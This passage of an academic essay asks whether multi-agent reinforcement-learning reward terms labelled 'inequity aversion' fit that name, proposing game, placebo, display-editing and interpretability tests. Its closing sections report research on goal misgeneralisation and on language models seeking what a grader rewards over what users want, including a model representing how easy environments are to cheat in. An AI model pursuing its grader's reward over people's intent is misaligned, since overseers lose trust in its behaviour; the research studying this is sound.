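All the agents in Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup and Harvest groups had the same abilities and got the same reward from an apple, so one that had more had usually done less of the work or eaten more than its share. Demir and colleagues asked what happens when agents start out unequal. Their example of two prisoners, one with five extra years for an earlier conviction, shows the difficulty. In each pair of numbers, the first is the first offender's payoff and the second is the repeat offender's.

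| | Repeat offender stays loyal | Repeat offender betrays |
|---|---|---|
| First offender stays loyal | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First offender betrays | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Without an inequity penalty, the repeat offender gains 1 by betraying a loyal partner, since the sentence falls from six years to five. With an alpha of 1, if both stay loyal, the repeat offender is five years worse off than the partner and has a utility of −6 − 5 = −11. Betrayal narrows the difference to two years and gives −5 − 2 = −7, so the gain from betraying rises to 4. The gain is the same if the partner betrays, and in general it is $1 + 3\alpha$, or 16 at an alpha of 5.

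The term has the opposite effect on the first offender, whose gain from betraying is $1 - 3\beta$. Loyalty is therefore the better choice when $\beta$ is above one third. With both effects, the repeat offender betrays a partner who stays loyal, and this exploitation makes the prisoners more equal. They serve five and three years, which is the smallest difference in the table but a year more in total than if both had stayed loyal.

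The term therefore measures inequality, not inequity. The extra five years come from the prisoner's record, and the loyal partner has done nothing unfair, but the formula still counts the difference in favor of harming that partner.

Demir and colleagues then trained agents in unequal versions of two games. One was the Harvest game in which the low-reward agents stopped moving. The beam in their Harvest removes an agent from play for 25 steps instead of fining it. When they gave half the agents a wider beam, the inequity term, which penalizes inequality, raised returns and reduced conflict compared with training without it, but it also widened the gap between the two kinds of agent.

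The other game was Coins, in which two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent gets a reward for taking any coin, but taking one of the other agent's colour gives the other agent a penalty larger than a coin's normal reward. The researchers made coins worth 0.5 to one agent and 1.5 to the other. Selfish agents took every coin they could reach and averaged a return of about zero. Agents with the inequity term showed some restraint, though the high-reward agent showed less.

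A second equality-based term, built on social value orientation, had a more harmful effect in Harvest. Low-reward agents targeted high-reward agents with the beam, because removing them narrowed the reward gap.

The proposed repair is to compare each agent with its own record. It replaces the smoothed reward $e_i^t$ with

$$\frac{e_i^t - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values the agent has had so far. Applied to the prisoners' full range of outcomes, this gives both of them 0.67 when they stay loyal, so mutual loyalty no longer carries a penalty. With the repaired term, both agents in Coins learned to collect only their own colour, and both kinds of agent in Harvest kept working with less conflict.

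This measure is closer to what people mean by fairness, but it too is flawed, because an agent's best result so far depends on what the others have let it have. If they have always kept it away from the apples, its maximum is low, and a few apples will make it look well off. The measure also leaves out effort, which equity theory includes.

The experiment can't show how much the new comparison contributed, because the researchers also had agents exchange information locally and gave each kind of agent its own multiplier on alpha and beta. In Harvest with unequal apple rewards, the multipliers were 4 and 6, so the repaired term also had several times more weight.

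### A tally against the human evidence

| Link in people | Closest result with agents | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| They give up money to avoid having less than another | Agents paid for fines in Harvest and pressed the free button in Take | Partial; a fine can leave a larger gap, and nobody offered the agents a share to refuse |
| Aversion to having less is separate from aversion to having more | Alpha helped in Harvest and beta in Cleanup | Supported in the original games; the benefit in Harvest did not survive in Mohamed and colleagues' version |
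| Those who are ahead share because they dislike the gap (disputed in people) | Presses in Give and Dictate; more equal shares without more cleaning in two-player Cleanup | Mixed; altruism also predicts the presses, and agents with double-value apples did not hold back |
| What each person puts in affects what is fair | The formula gives cleaners no credit for their work | Fails, as it does for people |
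| Intentions may change what people refuse | None | Untested |
| A person's weights carry over between games (mostly failed in people) | None | Untested |

None of these studies moved a trained agent into a second game. For the name, this is the most serious omission.

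## Which choices separate inequity aversion from its rivals?

Testing a trained agent in a second game can support calling its reward term "inequity aversion" only if inequity aversion predicts a choice in that game that other motives do not. Many games fail this requirement because the agent is always ahead of the other players or always behind them.

### Altruism when ahead, spite when behind

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, splits Fehr and Schmidt's two-player formula into two cases. A player who has more than the other gets

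$$U_i = (1-\beta)\,x_i + \beta\,x_j,$$

and a player who has less gets

$$U_i = (1+\alpha)\,x_i - \alpha\,x_j.$$

Compare this with a player who puts a fixed weight $w$ on the other's payoff, whoever is ahead:

$$U_i = x_i + w\,x_j.$$

A positive $w$ represents altruism, a negative $w$ spite, and a $w$ of zero selfishness. Dividing the expression for being ahead by $1-\beta$ changes no choices and turns it into altruism with a weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$. Dividing the expression for being behind by $1+\alpha$ turns it into spite with a weight of $-\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

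An agent with a beta of 0.3 that is always ahead chooses exactly as an altruist with a weight of 0.43 does. An agent with an alpha of 1 that is always behind chooses exactly as a spiteful agent with a weight of −0.5 does. More data from the same side will not distinguish inequity aversion from these rivals. The button games of Hughes and colleagues could not distinguish them either, because each agent with a button was always ahead or always behind.

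### Choosing the equal split twice

Suppose an agent chooses once between the payoffs (5, 5) and (6, 10), and once between (5, 5) and (6, 2), with its own payoff written first. With an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.3, the equal split is worth 5. Since (6, 10) is worth 6 − 1 × 4 = 2 and (6, 2) is worth 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.8, the agent takes the equal split both times.

An altruist with a weight of 0.4 values (5, 5) at 7, (6, 10) at 10 and (6, 2) at 6.8. A spiteful agent with a weight of −0.3 values them at 3.5, 3 and 5.4. The table adds maximin (concern for whoever is worst off) and another choice that separates maximin from altruism.

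| Motive | (5, 5) or (6, 10) | (5, 5) or (6, 2) | (5, 5) or (4, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Altruism | (6, 10) | (5, 5) | (4, 12) |
| Maximin | (6, 10) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Spite | (5, 5) | (6, 2) | (5, 5) |
| Selfishness | (6, 10) | (6, 2) | (5, 5) |

The result holds for any weights on altruism and spite. An altruist would always choose (6, 10) over (5, 5), because it gives both agents more. A selfish or spiteful agent would always choose (6, 2) over (5, 5), because that gives it more and the other agent less. So if an agent wants more for itself but chooses (5, 5) both times, how it values the other's payoff must depend on who is ahead.

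Altruism and maximin predict different choices between (5, 5) and (4, 12). An altruistic agent chooses (4, 12), giving up 1 so that the other gains 7, whereas a maximin agent chooses (5, 5) because (4, 12) lowers the smallest payoff from 5 to 4.

An agent that has only learned to pick the option with two equal numbers would also produce the top row of the table. A choice between (5, 5) and (7, 6) distinguishes it from an inequity-averse agent. With a beta of 0.3, (7, 6) is worth 6.7 to the inequity-averse agent and (5, 5) is worth 5, so it should take (7, 6).

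The size of the gap also needs to vary. Taking (5, 5) over (6, 10) requires an alpha above 0.25, because the agent gives up 1 to avoid a gap of 4. Taking (5, 5) over (6, 2) likewise requires a beta above 0.25. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compares an "envious" simulated agent, with an alpha of 0.75 and a beta of 0.25, with a "guilt-heavy" one that has these weights reversed. The envious agent would be indifferent between (5, 5) and (6, 2), and the guilt-heavy one between (5, 5) and (6, 10). The economist Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test deals with this by comparing an equal split with a series of unequal ones, in which the other person is sometimes ahead and sometimes behind.

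Hughes and colleagues found that an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05 worked best. Under the original formula, these weights give the spite pattern, because (6, 2) is worth 5.8. If smoothing raises the effective beta to 1, as it does at a combined decay of 0.95, the same agent should take the equal split both times. A researcher has to decide which scale applies before running the test, or either result could count as a success.

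When alpha is zero, no choice can separate the motives, because the formula can be rewritten as

$$U_i = (1-\beta)\,x_i + \beta\,\min(x_i,\, x_j).$$

This is a mixture of self-interest and maximin. It describes an agent that gains from raising the other to its own level but not beyond. *Inferring Hidden Motives* suggests that what Fehr and Schmidt called guilt may be better understood as this kind of "conditional altruism". Mohamed and colleagues trained some agents with an alpha of zero, so "conditionally altruistic" would fit those agents' reward term just as well as "inequity-averse".

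### A penalty on ratios

Demir and colleagues also trained agents on a term that can pass the two-sided test without using Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Their version of social value orientation treats the two smoothed rewards as the sides of a triangle and computes an angle from them:

$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{other's reward}}{\text{own reward}}\right).$$

Demir and colleagues penalise the distance between this angle and a target. A target of 45 degrees rewards equality. With the angle in radians and a weight of 5 on the penalty, (6, 10) is worth about 4.8 and (6, 2) about 3.7, so this agent also takes (5, 5) both times.

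Adding 100 to every payoff separates the two terms. The gap between 106 and 110 is still 4, so an agent with an alpha of 1 still prefers (105, 105). But the angle is now only about one degree from its target, so the agent trained on angles should take (106, 110). Both agents dislike inequality, so this test is much better evidence of which formula the agent learned than of whether the everyday name fits.

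### Work and intentions

The remaining tests again use an alpha of 1, a beta of 0.3, an altruism weight of 0.4 and a spite weight of −0.3.

One test to separate equity from equality has two agents clean a river, then has one of them choose between (6, 6) and (7, 3), with the chooser's payoff listed first. The chooser did half of the cleaning in one version and 70% in the other. Fehr and Schmidt's formula, altruism and maximin all predict (6, 6) in both versions, while selfishness and spite predict (7, 3) in both. Only equity in Adams's sense, where shares should match what each side put in, predicts a switch from (6, 6) to (7, 3) when the chooser did 70% of the cleaning. The test is fair only if the chooser has some record of how much each agent cleaned, either in its memory or in what it observes.

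An agent that follows the formula perfectly will fail this test, though it could still earn the name "inequality-averse".

A similar comparison can test whether intentions matter. In one version, the partner presses a button that moves apples to its own side. In the other, uneven apple growth produces the same payoffs by chance. The formula predicts the same response to both, while reciprocity, the tendency to repay kind acts with kindness and harmful ones with harm, predicts a reaction only to the button press.

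*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) shows how reciprocity can be mistaken for inequity aversion. Its language-model agents repeatedly choose a number, and a high number from one agent lowers the other's profit. In round 6, the researchers made the opponent betray the agent by choosing 5.625, and the agent responded with 5. In round 7, they made the opponent apologise by dropping to 2.5, and the agent lowered its choice to 3.75. The researchers fitted an inequity-aversion weight to these choices and got 1 after the betrayal and 0 after the apology.

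A weight that appears and vanishes within two rounds is hard to interpret as a dislike of unequal outcomes. The paper describes the behaviour as tit-for-tat, which is a form of reciprocity. The calculation for round 6 also assumes that the agent's trust had fallen to zero. A single choice can't determine both a trust weight and an inequity weight, so the inequity weight of 1 depends on that assumption.

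### Refusals and fines

In the ultimatum game, an inequity-averse responder should refuse any share below $\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$, so a researcher can predict the refusal threshold from the alpha used in training. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) uses a form of the game with people in which the proposer chooses between an even split of 100 and one unequal split. The unequal split leaves the responder with 40, 35, 30, 25, 20 or 15, depending on the version.

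An agent trained with an alpha of 1 should accept offers of 40 and 35 and refuse the rest. With an alpha of 0.5, it should refuse only 20 and 15, and be indifferent at 25. Agents with alphas of 2.5 and 5 should both refuse all six offers, so distinguishing them requires an offer such as 44, which only the agent with the higher alpha should refuse. These figures again assume the original formula. At a combined decay of 0.95, an alpha of 1 acts like an alpha of 20, and the lowest offer the agent should accept rises from 33 to about 49.

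Refusals alone can't rule out spite, because a spite weight of −0.5 also gives a refusal threshold of one third for a player who is behind. Offers aren't a good measure of beta either, because a proposer may offer more simply for fear of a refusal, yet *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimates beta from the average offer.

Fines can separate spite from inequity aversion if the agent can stop at equality. Suppose each fine lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the other agent's by 4, and the payoffs start at (10, 16). One fine gives (9, 12), two give (8, 8) and three give (7, 4). An inequity-averse agent values these four outcomes at 4, 6, 8 and 6.1, so it should fine twice and stop. A spiteful agent values them at 5.2, 5.4, 5.6 and 5.8, so it should keep fining. The 50-point fine in Cleanup and Harvest is far too large for this comparison.

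### Cooperation with a known defector

A prisoner's dilemma can separate inequity aversion from altruism, provided the agent knows what its partner has done. Suppose two cooperators get 6 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 8 while the cooperator gets nothing.

The inequity-averse agent cooperates with a known cooperator because it gets 6 for cooperating and 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 5.6 for defecting. It defects against a known defector because cooperating would leave it 8 behind. The altruist cooperates in both cases, since even against a defector it values cooperation at 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 and defection at 2.8.

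If both agents move at once, the result also depends on what the agent expects. Hashidate derives the general condition. Let $q$ be the probability that the partner cooperates. With the payoffs above, an inequity-averse player cooperates only if

$$q\beta - (1-q)\alpha \ge 0.25.$$

An inequity-averse agent with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.3 cooperates only if the probability $q$ it assigns to its partner cooperating is at least 0.96. An altruist with a weight above one third cooperates whatever it expects its partner to do. A researcher who sees an agent defect in the simultaneous game therefore can't tell whether it lacks inequity aversion or doubts that its partner will cooperate. Letting the partner move first removes this ambiguity, because the agent then knows what its partner chose.

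The table collects the predictions. It assumes that everyone has done equal work except in the column on work.

| Motive | (6, 6) or (7, 3) after work | Low ultimatum offers | Fines from (10, 16) | Partner's move known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion (the formula) | (6, 6), whoever worked | Refuses below 1/3, whatever the source | Two, then stops | Copies the partner |
| Equity | (7, 3) only after doing most of the work | As for the formula | As for the formula | As for the formula |
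| Reciprocity | No clear prediction | Refuses only offers a partner chose | Only if the partner caused the gap | Copies the partner |
| Altruism | (6, 6) | Accepts | None | Cooperates with either |
| Maximin | (6, 6) | Accepts | None | Copies the partner |
| Spite | (7, 3) | Refuses below 0.23, whatever the source | Continues past equality | Defects |
| Selfishness | (7, 3) | Accepts | None | Defects |

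Before applying these tests to an inequity-averse agent, researchers can check them on agents trained with reward terms for altruism, spite and the remaining rivals. If the tests cannot distinguish agents whose reward terms are known, they will reveal little about a disputed case. Some of these comparison agents already exist. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* trained "utilitarian" agents, which each receive the group's average reward, alongside selfish and inequity-averse ones.

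Testing with new partners also matters. If the payoffs stay the same, all the motives in the table except reciprocity predict the same choices with a stranger as with a familiar partner. A large change in choices would suggest that the agent had learned a convention with its training partners. Hughes and colleagues warn that agents trained on a group reward overfit to their co-players, and agents that train together on an inequity penalty could easily do the same. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) tests a different trait by pairing its agents with partners they had not met in training.

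### What language models choose

Researchers have run several of these games on language models. Most of the models had no inequity penalty in training, so it is unclear whether a fitted alpha and beta describe anything stable.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave ten open-weight models a dictator game and collected about 120 responses from each. As a control, they added the "pie game", in which the other player chooses between the two portions. A selfish player should cut the pie in half, so an even split shows that a model can work out what the rules reward. All eight models in the reported pie results split it roughly evenly.

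In the dictator game, most models also offered close to half, whereas Gemma 3 offered nothing. But some models' offers varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. Mistral Small 3.2 gave away about 6% when advising the dictator, 29% when addressed as the dictator, and 51% when the prompt described the game in the third person and asked it to play that role. Describing the division as a currency exchange also made models more self-interested. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) proposes routinely checking neutral variations of a prompt, which seems sensible given differences this large.

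Cook and colleagues estimate a weight on the dictator's own lead of roughly 1.5 to 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could fit, and conclude that the models are more averse to inequality than people are. (They call this weight alpha, although Fehr and Schmidt called it beta.) But in a dictator game, any weight above 0.5 predicts an even split, so how far the estimate exceeds 0.5 depends on the assumed pattern of random error. The game also provides little evidence about aversion to being behind, because even a selfish dictator never gives away more than half.

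An even split in this game also leaves the total unchanged. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) used allocation problems in which equality could conflict with efficiency. In one of them, people gave the perfectly equal allocation in 32.6% of responses, while GPT-4o gave it once in 100 responses and the other models never did. Increasing the inequality of the alternatives did not change this. The two studies used different models, but their results are consistent with many models splitting evenly when this does not reduce the total and otherwise favouring the larger total.

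*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. GPT gave away more than people do in the dictator game, but as a responder in the ultimatum game it accepted as little as $1 in all 100 runs. Being generous when ahead and not resisting being behind is the pattern expected under altruism or maximin.

The most thorough study so far is Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave three models fifteen sets of choices, including the Equality Equivalence Test, and three games with a scripted partner. In one game players contribute to a common fund, in another they contribute to prevent a shared loss, and in the third they draw on a resource that can run out. Each game had 500 scenarios with different starting gaps, rates of return and partner strategies.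 They then fitted weights for the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental outcome, while allowing for short-sighted or erratic choices.

Without any instruction about what to value, the models' weight on the payoff gap was close to zero everywhere. They valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own in the separate choices but gave it almost no weight in the games. The same model would therefore produce the altruism pattern in the separate choices and the selfish pattern in the games, and would not produce the inequity aversion pattern in either setting.

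Their utility function has a limitation that matters here. It uses a single weight for gaps in both directions and a share for the partner's payoff that can't be negative. Rewriting it in Fehr and Schmidt's terms gives

$$\beta - \alpha = 2\theta_a,$$

where $\theta_a$ is the partner's share. The model therefore can't represent an agent that minds being behind more than being ahead, which is what Fehr and Schmidt assumed about people. An agent with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.3 would need a share of −0.35. This does not undermine the finding that the models cared little about gaps, but the method would need a second weight before anyone could use it to check an agent trained on both penalties.

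### The circularity objection

Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value. When the instructions were to care only about equality, which corresponds to a weight of 1, the average weight estimated from the games was 0.982. This is reassuring about the method, but it is unsurprising that a model told to pursue equality did so.

The same objection applies to reward terms. If an agent loses reward whenever payoffs differ, and training works, it will learn to keep payoffs close together. Citing this behaviour as evidence of inequity aversion is circular, because the researcher gave that name to the formula that rewarded it.

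Behaviour learned from a reward can still reflect inequity aversion, just as a person whose parents praised sharing may come to dislike unfairness. But many different rules can earn the same reward in training. In Cleanup, one agent might compare its earnings with the others' and clean when it is ahead. Another might clean whenever it has eaten recently and the river looks dirty, which also reduces the penalty but involves no comparison of earnings.

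A new game can separate such rules. Manning and Horton (2025) make this point in *General Social Agents* about language models that simulate people. A model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might match human offers in a $20 dictator game perfectly, but the instruction makes no sense with only $5 to divide. Testing the model on held-out data from the $20 game would not reveal the problem, because the instruction would fit those data too.

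They tested the idea with a game in which two players each request an amount of money and one earns a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than the other. Some prompts described how many steps ahead a player reasons, which is what the theory of the game concerns. Others were placebos that assigned the model a historical figure, a Myers-Briggs personality type or a particular number to choose. Some placebos matched people's choices in one version of the game but failed in others. In four new games, the theory-based prompts reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with a model given no extra instructions.

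Manning and Horton then defined a population of 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the theory-based agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the model without extra instructions. Random drawing would be just as useful for reward terms. A researcher could define a large set of payoff pairs on both sides of equality, draw the test choices from it at random, and publish the predictions before training. This would also address the reviewer's suspicion that Hughes and colleagues picked favourable games.

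Transfer tests only partly answer the circularity objection, because the new game may be too similar to the old one. Abels and colleagues found that weights fitted in one game often predicted choices in another about as well as knowing the model's instructions did, or better, which is evidence of consistency. But every game asked for a number from 0 to 10 and described the outcomes in the same terms, so a habit of choosing low numbers could also carry over from one game to another.

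Even perfect transfer to new games would show only that the agent had learned what the formula specifies. If the formula ignores work and intentions, success in those games is evidence of aversion to inequality, not unfairness. The set should therefore include the tests of work and intentions, although training on the formula gives no reason to expect the agent to pass them.

Agents that learn from images also pose a practical difficulty, because they have to learn the controls of a new game, and learning requires reward. If the inequity penalty stays on, the agent may just learn the right answer for that game. If the researcher turns it off, the agent may unlearn the aversion. One solution is to teach the controls in a version with no other agent, then add the partner and switch learning off. Language models avoid this difficulty, but Cook and colleagues found models citing the literature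 on these games. Phi 4 defended a dictator offer of 40% partly by saying that such offers "are commonly accepted", which is irrelevant when the dictator keeps everything after a refusal.

Interpreting an agent's failure in a new game takes as much care as interpreting its success. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, recommend asking both whether a behaviour reliably implies the construct and whether the behaviour's absence implies that the construct is missing. People who can do arithmetic still make mistakes, and an agent that never presses a new button may not have learned what the button does.

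An agent may also misjudge who is ahead. Mohamed and colleagues trained agents that saw only part of the map and had to estimate how well the others were doing. With one design, the inequity-averse agents reacted to gaps that did not exist and earned nothing in Cleanup. Such an agent might fail every test described here while still responding to the inequality it estimates. Showing it both payoffs directly, in a format used during its training, would help distinguish a missing aversion from a mistaken estimate.

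## Does comparison with others drive the trained agent?

An agent may make every choice that inequity aversion predicts without comparing its earnings with anyone else's. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe the general problem as producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons. To find out whether comparison drives the agent's choices, researchers have to change the others' earnings, or what the agent sees of them, and check whether its behaviour changes.

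### A goal that the reward did not name

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in situations outside training but pursues an unintended goal. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward was for collecting a coin, always placed at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, running right had earned the same reward as seeking the coin, so nothing had pushed the agent towards one goal rather than the other.

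In Cleanup, "clean when ahead" and "clean after eating" are similarly hard to tell apart during training.

Later work suggests that the goal an agent learns is partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most then trained on another object. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the colours and shapes were new to every agent.

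The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training had not required this consistency. An agent can therefore have orderly preferences in new situations, even if its designers neither chose nor named those preferences.

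Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. An inequity-trained agent sees a large dirty river and receives a few numbers for the players' smoothed rewards. It could well learn to respond to the river because the river is easier to detect, although nobody has tested this contrast.

Goals learned in the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the two target objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents valued that feature more and the new feature less than they otherwise would have. Teaching agents to gather apples alone before adding partners and a penalty may therefore produce different agents than using the penalty from the start. A paper that names a trait should report the order of training as well as the reward formula.

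### A term that only helps the agent learn

A reward term can also speed up learning without changing which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) examines when this happens in shaping, the practice of adding rewards for progress so that an agent does not have to find the final goal by chance. Shaping can go wrong. In one case the paper discusses, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in small circles.

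Their solution gives every state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole episode, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is set to 0 at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent can't affect its starting state, so this term adds the same amount to every policy's expected return and doesn't change which policy is best.

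Someone could build an inequity term from a potential equal to −0.05 times an agent's lead over the others, with no discounting. If a lead of 4 opens up, the agent loses 0.2. It gets the 0.2 back when the lead closes, say ten steps later, or at the end of the episode if the lead never closes. If the penalty applied at every step instead, the agent would lose 10 × 0.05 × 4 = 2 over those ten steps.

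Both terms contain the same gap and the same weight, but an agent that learned perfectly from the potential-based one would behave selfishly. An agent motivated by inequity aversion would still give something up for a smaller gap after learning everything it could from the game. The potential-based term provides no such motive, even if the code labels it "inequity".

The penalty that Hughes and colleagues used applies to the gap at every step and is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. But they explain its success largely in terms of learning, crediting "a profitable interaction with policy learnability" and describing the fines in Harvest as a "shaping reward", in a looser sense than Ng's. The penalty may work partly by changing which policy is best and partly by helping agents learn. Training a group on the potential-based version would help to separate these effects,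 because that version also gives a prompt signal when a gap opens but does not change which policy is best.

If the potential-based version produced as much lasting cooperation as the original, it would be hard to defend naming the reward term after a motive. But when several agents learn at once, shaping can affect which of several stable patterns the group settles into, even though it leaves each agent's best reply to the others unchanged, so a single successful group would be weak evidence.

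### Changing the training

A placebo term matches the real reward term in size and timing but lacks the information the name refers to. For inequity aversion, that information is how the agent's neighbours are doing.

It is better to take the other players' smoothed rewards from a separate group, at the same point in its own episode, than to shuffle them. Shuffling them among those players would leave the penalty exactly the same, because the formula averages over all of them. Shuffling them across time would remove the information but also disrupt the timing, which the delay experiment has already shown to matter. A separate group should be easy to arrange, since the algorithm that Hughes and colleagues used already ran 24 copies of the game at once.

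The agent should also see these borrowed numbers, or it would receive penalties that contradict its display.

Under this placebo, an agent that is ahead of everyone can still reduce its penalty by eating less, so restraint in Harvest could persist for a reason unrelated to its neighbours. Cleaning is a better measure because it gives real neighbours more apples but does nothing for a group in another copy of the game. Agents that clean because of the comparison should therefore stop. Fining should also stop, because a fine can't lower the earnings of someone in another copy.

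A stricter placebo replays to one agent the whole series of penalties that another agent received. The agent receiving the replay can't influence these penalties, so they can't change its best policy. If cooperation still rises, the cause must be a side effect, such as noisier rewards that lead agents to try more actions. The control by Mohamed and colleagues that only rescaled each agent's own reward was a step in this direction, but it did not match the size and timing of an inequity penalty.

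Matching takes some care, because agents that behave differently soon receive different penalties. Researchers should record the average and spread of the penalties in both groups and adjust the placebo when either measure differs between the groups.

Another test removes the maximum from the formula. For two players, the penalty for a lead then becomes $-\beta(x_i - x_j)$, whoever is ahead. This is ordinary altruism with a fixed weight. If agents trained this way behave like those trained on the full formula, including both when they are ahead and when they are behind, the comparison contributed nothing.

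| Change to the training | Result that supports the name | Result that undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Others' rewards come from an unrelated group | Cleaning and fining stop | They continue |
| Another agent's penalties are replayed | Agents behave like selfish ones | Cooperation still rises |
| A real and a placebo term, each both prompt and delayed | The real term does better when both are prompt | A prompt placebo does as well |
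| The potential-based version replaces the penalty | Less lasting cooperation | As much lasting cooperation |
| Alpha or beta is set to 0 | Only the reaction to being behind, or only the reaction to being ahead, disappears | Both disappear, or neither does |
| The formula no longer switches at equality | Choices on one side of equality change | No choices change |

These experiments show whether comparison was needed to produce the behaviour, but not whether the trained agent still compares itself with others. A real penalty for being ahead might teach an agent to clean whenever the river gets dirty, and the agent could then ignore its neighbours completely. The placebo would not have taught this habit, so the real term would pass the placebo test even though its name did not describe the trained agent.

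### Changing what the trained agent sees

The remaining tests freeze the weights, so the agent can't learn during the test. An experimenter can change the smoothed rewards shown to the agent without changing the picture of the game.

In this example, an agent trained only with an aversion to being ahead sees a display with a 6 for itself and a 6 for each of the others. The table gives the change in cleaning that each of four rules would produce when the experimenter edits the display. The agent's own number comes first.

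| Rule the agent may have learned | Own number raised (10, 6) | Others' numbers lowered (6, 2) | All raised (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean when ahead | More | More | No change |
| Clean after eating | More | No change | More |
| Clean when others have little | No change | More | Less |
| Clean when the river is dirty | No change | No change | No change |

Each rule produces a different row of results, so three edits are enough to tell the rules apart. The last column matters most for the name, because an agent that responds to the difference between its own number and others' numbers should not change its behavior when everyone's number rises by the same amount.

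An agent may also react to a neighbour's earnings because they are evidence about the game. If the others are earning a lot, there are probably plenty of apples in the field. To rule this out, the experimenter can keep the others' total constant and change only how it is divided. For example, an agent in Harvest could have 6 while the display shows the other four with either 6, 6, 6 and 6 or 2, 2, 10 and 10, both of which total 24.

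With an alpha of 5, a beta of 0 and the original formula, fining a player in the equal group lowers the agent's utility from 6 to 1.25. In the unequal group, fining one of the players with 10 raises it from −4 to −1.25. An agent that dislikes being behind should therefore fine more often when it sees the unequal numbers, while an agent that fines whenever the group as a whole is eating too much should fine equally often in both cases.

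The edited numbers must be ones the agent could have seen in training, or its behaviour may change only because the input is unfamiliar. Numbers from the display in another real episode work well. A control edit of similar size to something irrelevant, such as the colour of a wall, also helps. If cleaning changes just as much after the control edit, the agent is sensitive to edits in general.

Removing the partner, as researchers did with the capuchins, is less straightforward in Cleanup, because a solitary agent benefits from its own cleaning. Dictate suits this test better, because pressing the button gives the apples to nobody when the other room is empty. If the agent presses the button when it has a partner and stops when the room is empty, it is at least responding to the partner, but if it presses just as often, it has probably learned to press the button whether or not anyone gets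 the apples.

Finally, the experimenter can hide the others' earnings by showing the agent its own in their place. If comparison drives the sharing, most of the sharing should stop. If it continues, the agent may still be working out the others' earnings by watching its neighbours eat, since it sees an area of 15 by 15 cells. Researchers would have to hide the neighbours' meals as well before concluding that the agent doesn't compare.

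### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. They often use a probe, a simple formula fitted to read some quantity from the network's internal activity. For an agent trained with an inequity term, the obvious quantity to look for is its lead over the others.

Finding the agent's lead with a probe would be weak evidence that comparison drives the agent. The agent receives all the smoothed rewards as inputs, and its lead is its own smoothed reward minus the average of the others. A probe could therefore also find the lead in a network that passes these inputs along without using them. A signal that stays flat while the agent is behind and rises once it is ahead would be stronger evidence, because the agent would have had to compute it.

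Researchers would then have to change the signal. Without altering the display, they could shift the internal activity in the direction that corresponds to a larger lead and see whether the agent cleans more. As controls, they should shift it by the same amount in a random direction and in the direction for the agent's own earnings. If only the first shift increases cleaning, the network contains something that varies with relative standing and alters choices. That would largely meet Borsboom's requirement that the attribute cause the outcomes of the test.

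Nobody appears to have done this with an inequity-trained agent, but parts of it have precedents. In the Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, researchers used tools from neuroscience to find that agents searching for food had developed a memory of food patches and a form of planning. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a large language model, Claude Fable 5, represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in. Steering the model against its representation of the grader, the program that scores its work, changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

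A failed search would be harder to interpret. The agent might store the comparison in a form that the probe can't read.

### Separating two motives that usually agree

The study by Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, is a good template for these tests. They asked whether language models do what their users and developers want or what their grader rewards. The two agree in most of training, so ordinary behaviour can't show which one a model follows. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

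The researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and the users preferred another. In a second set, these preferences were reversed. The researchers trained a separate copy of the same model on each set and compared how the two copies wrote code. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognised such statements as a test.

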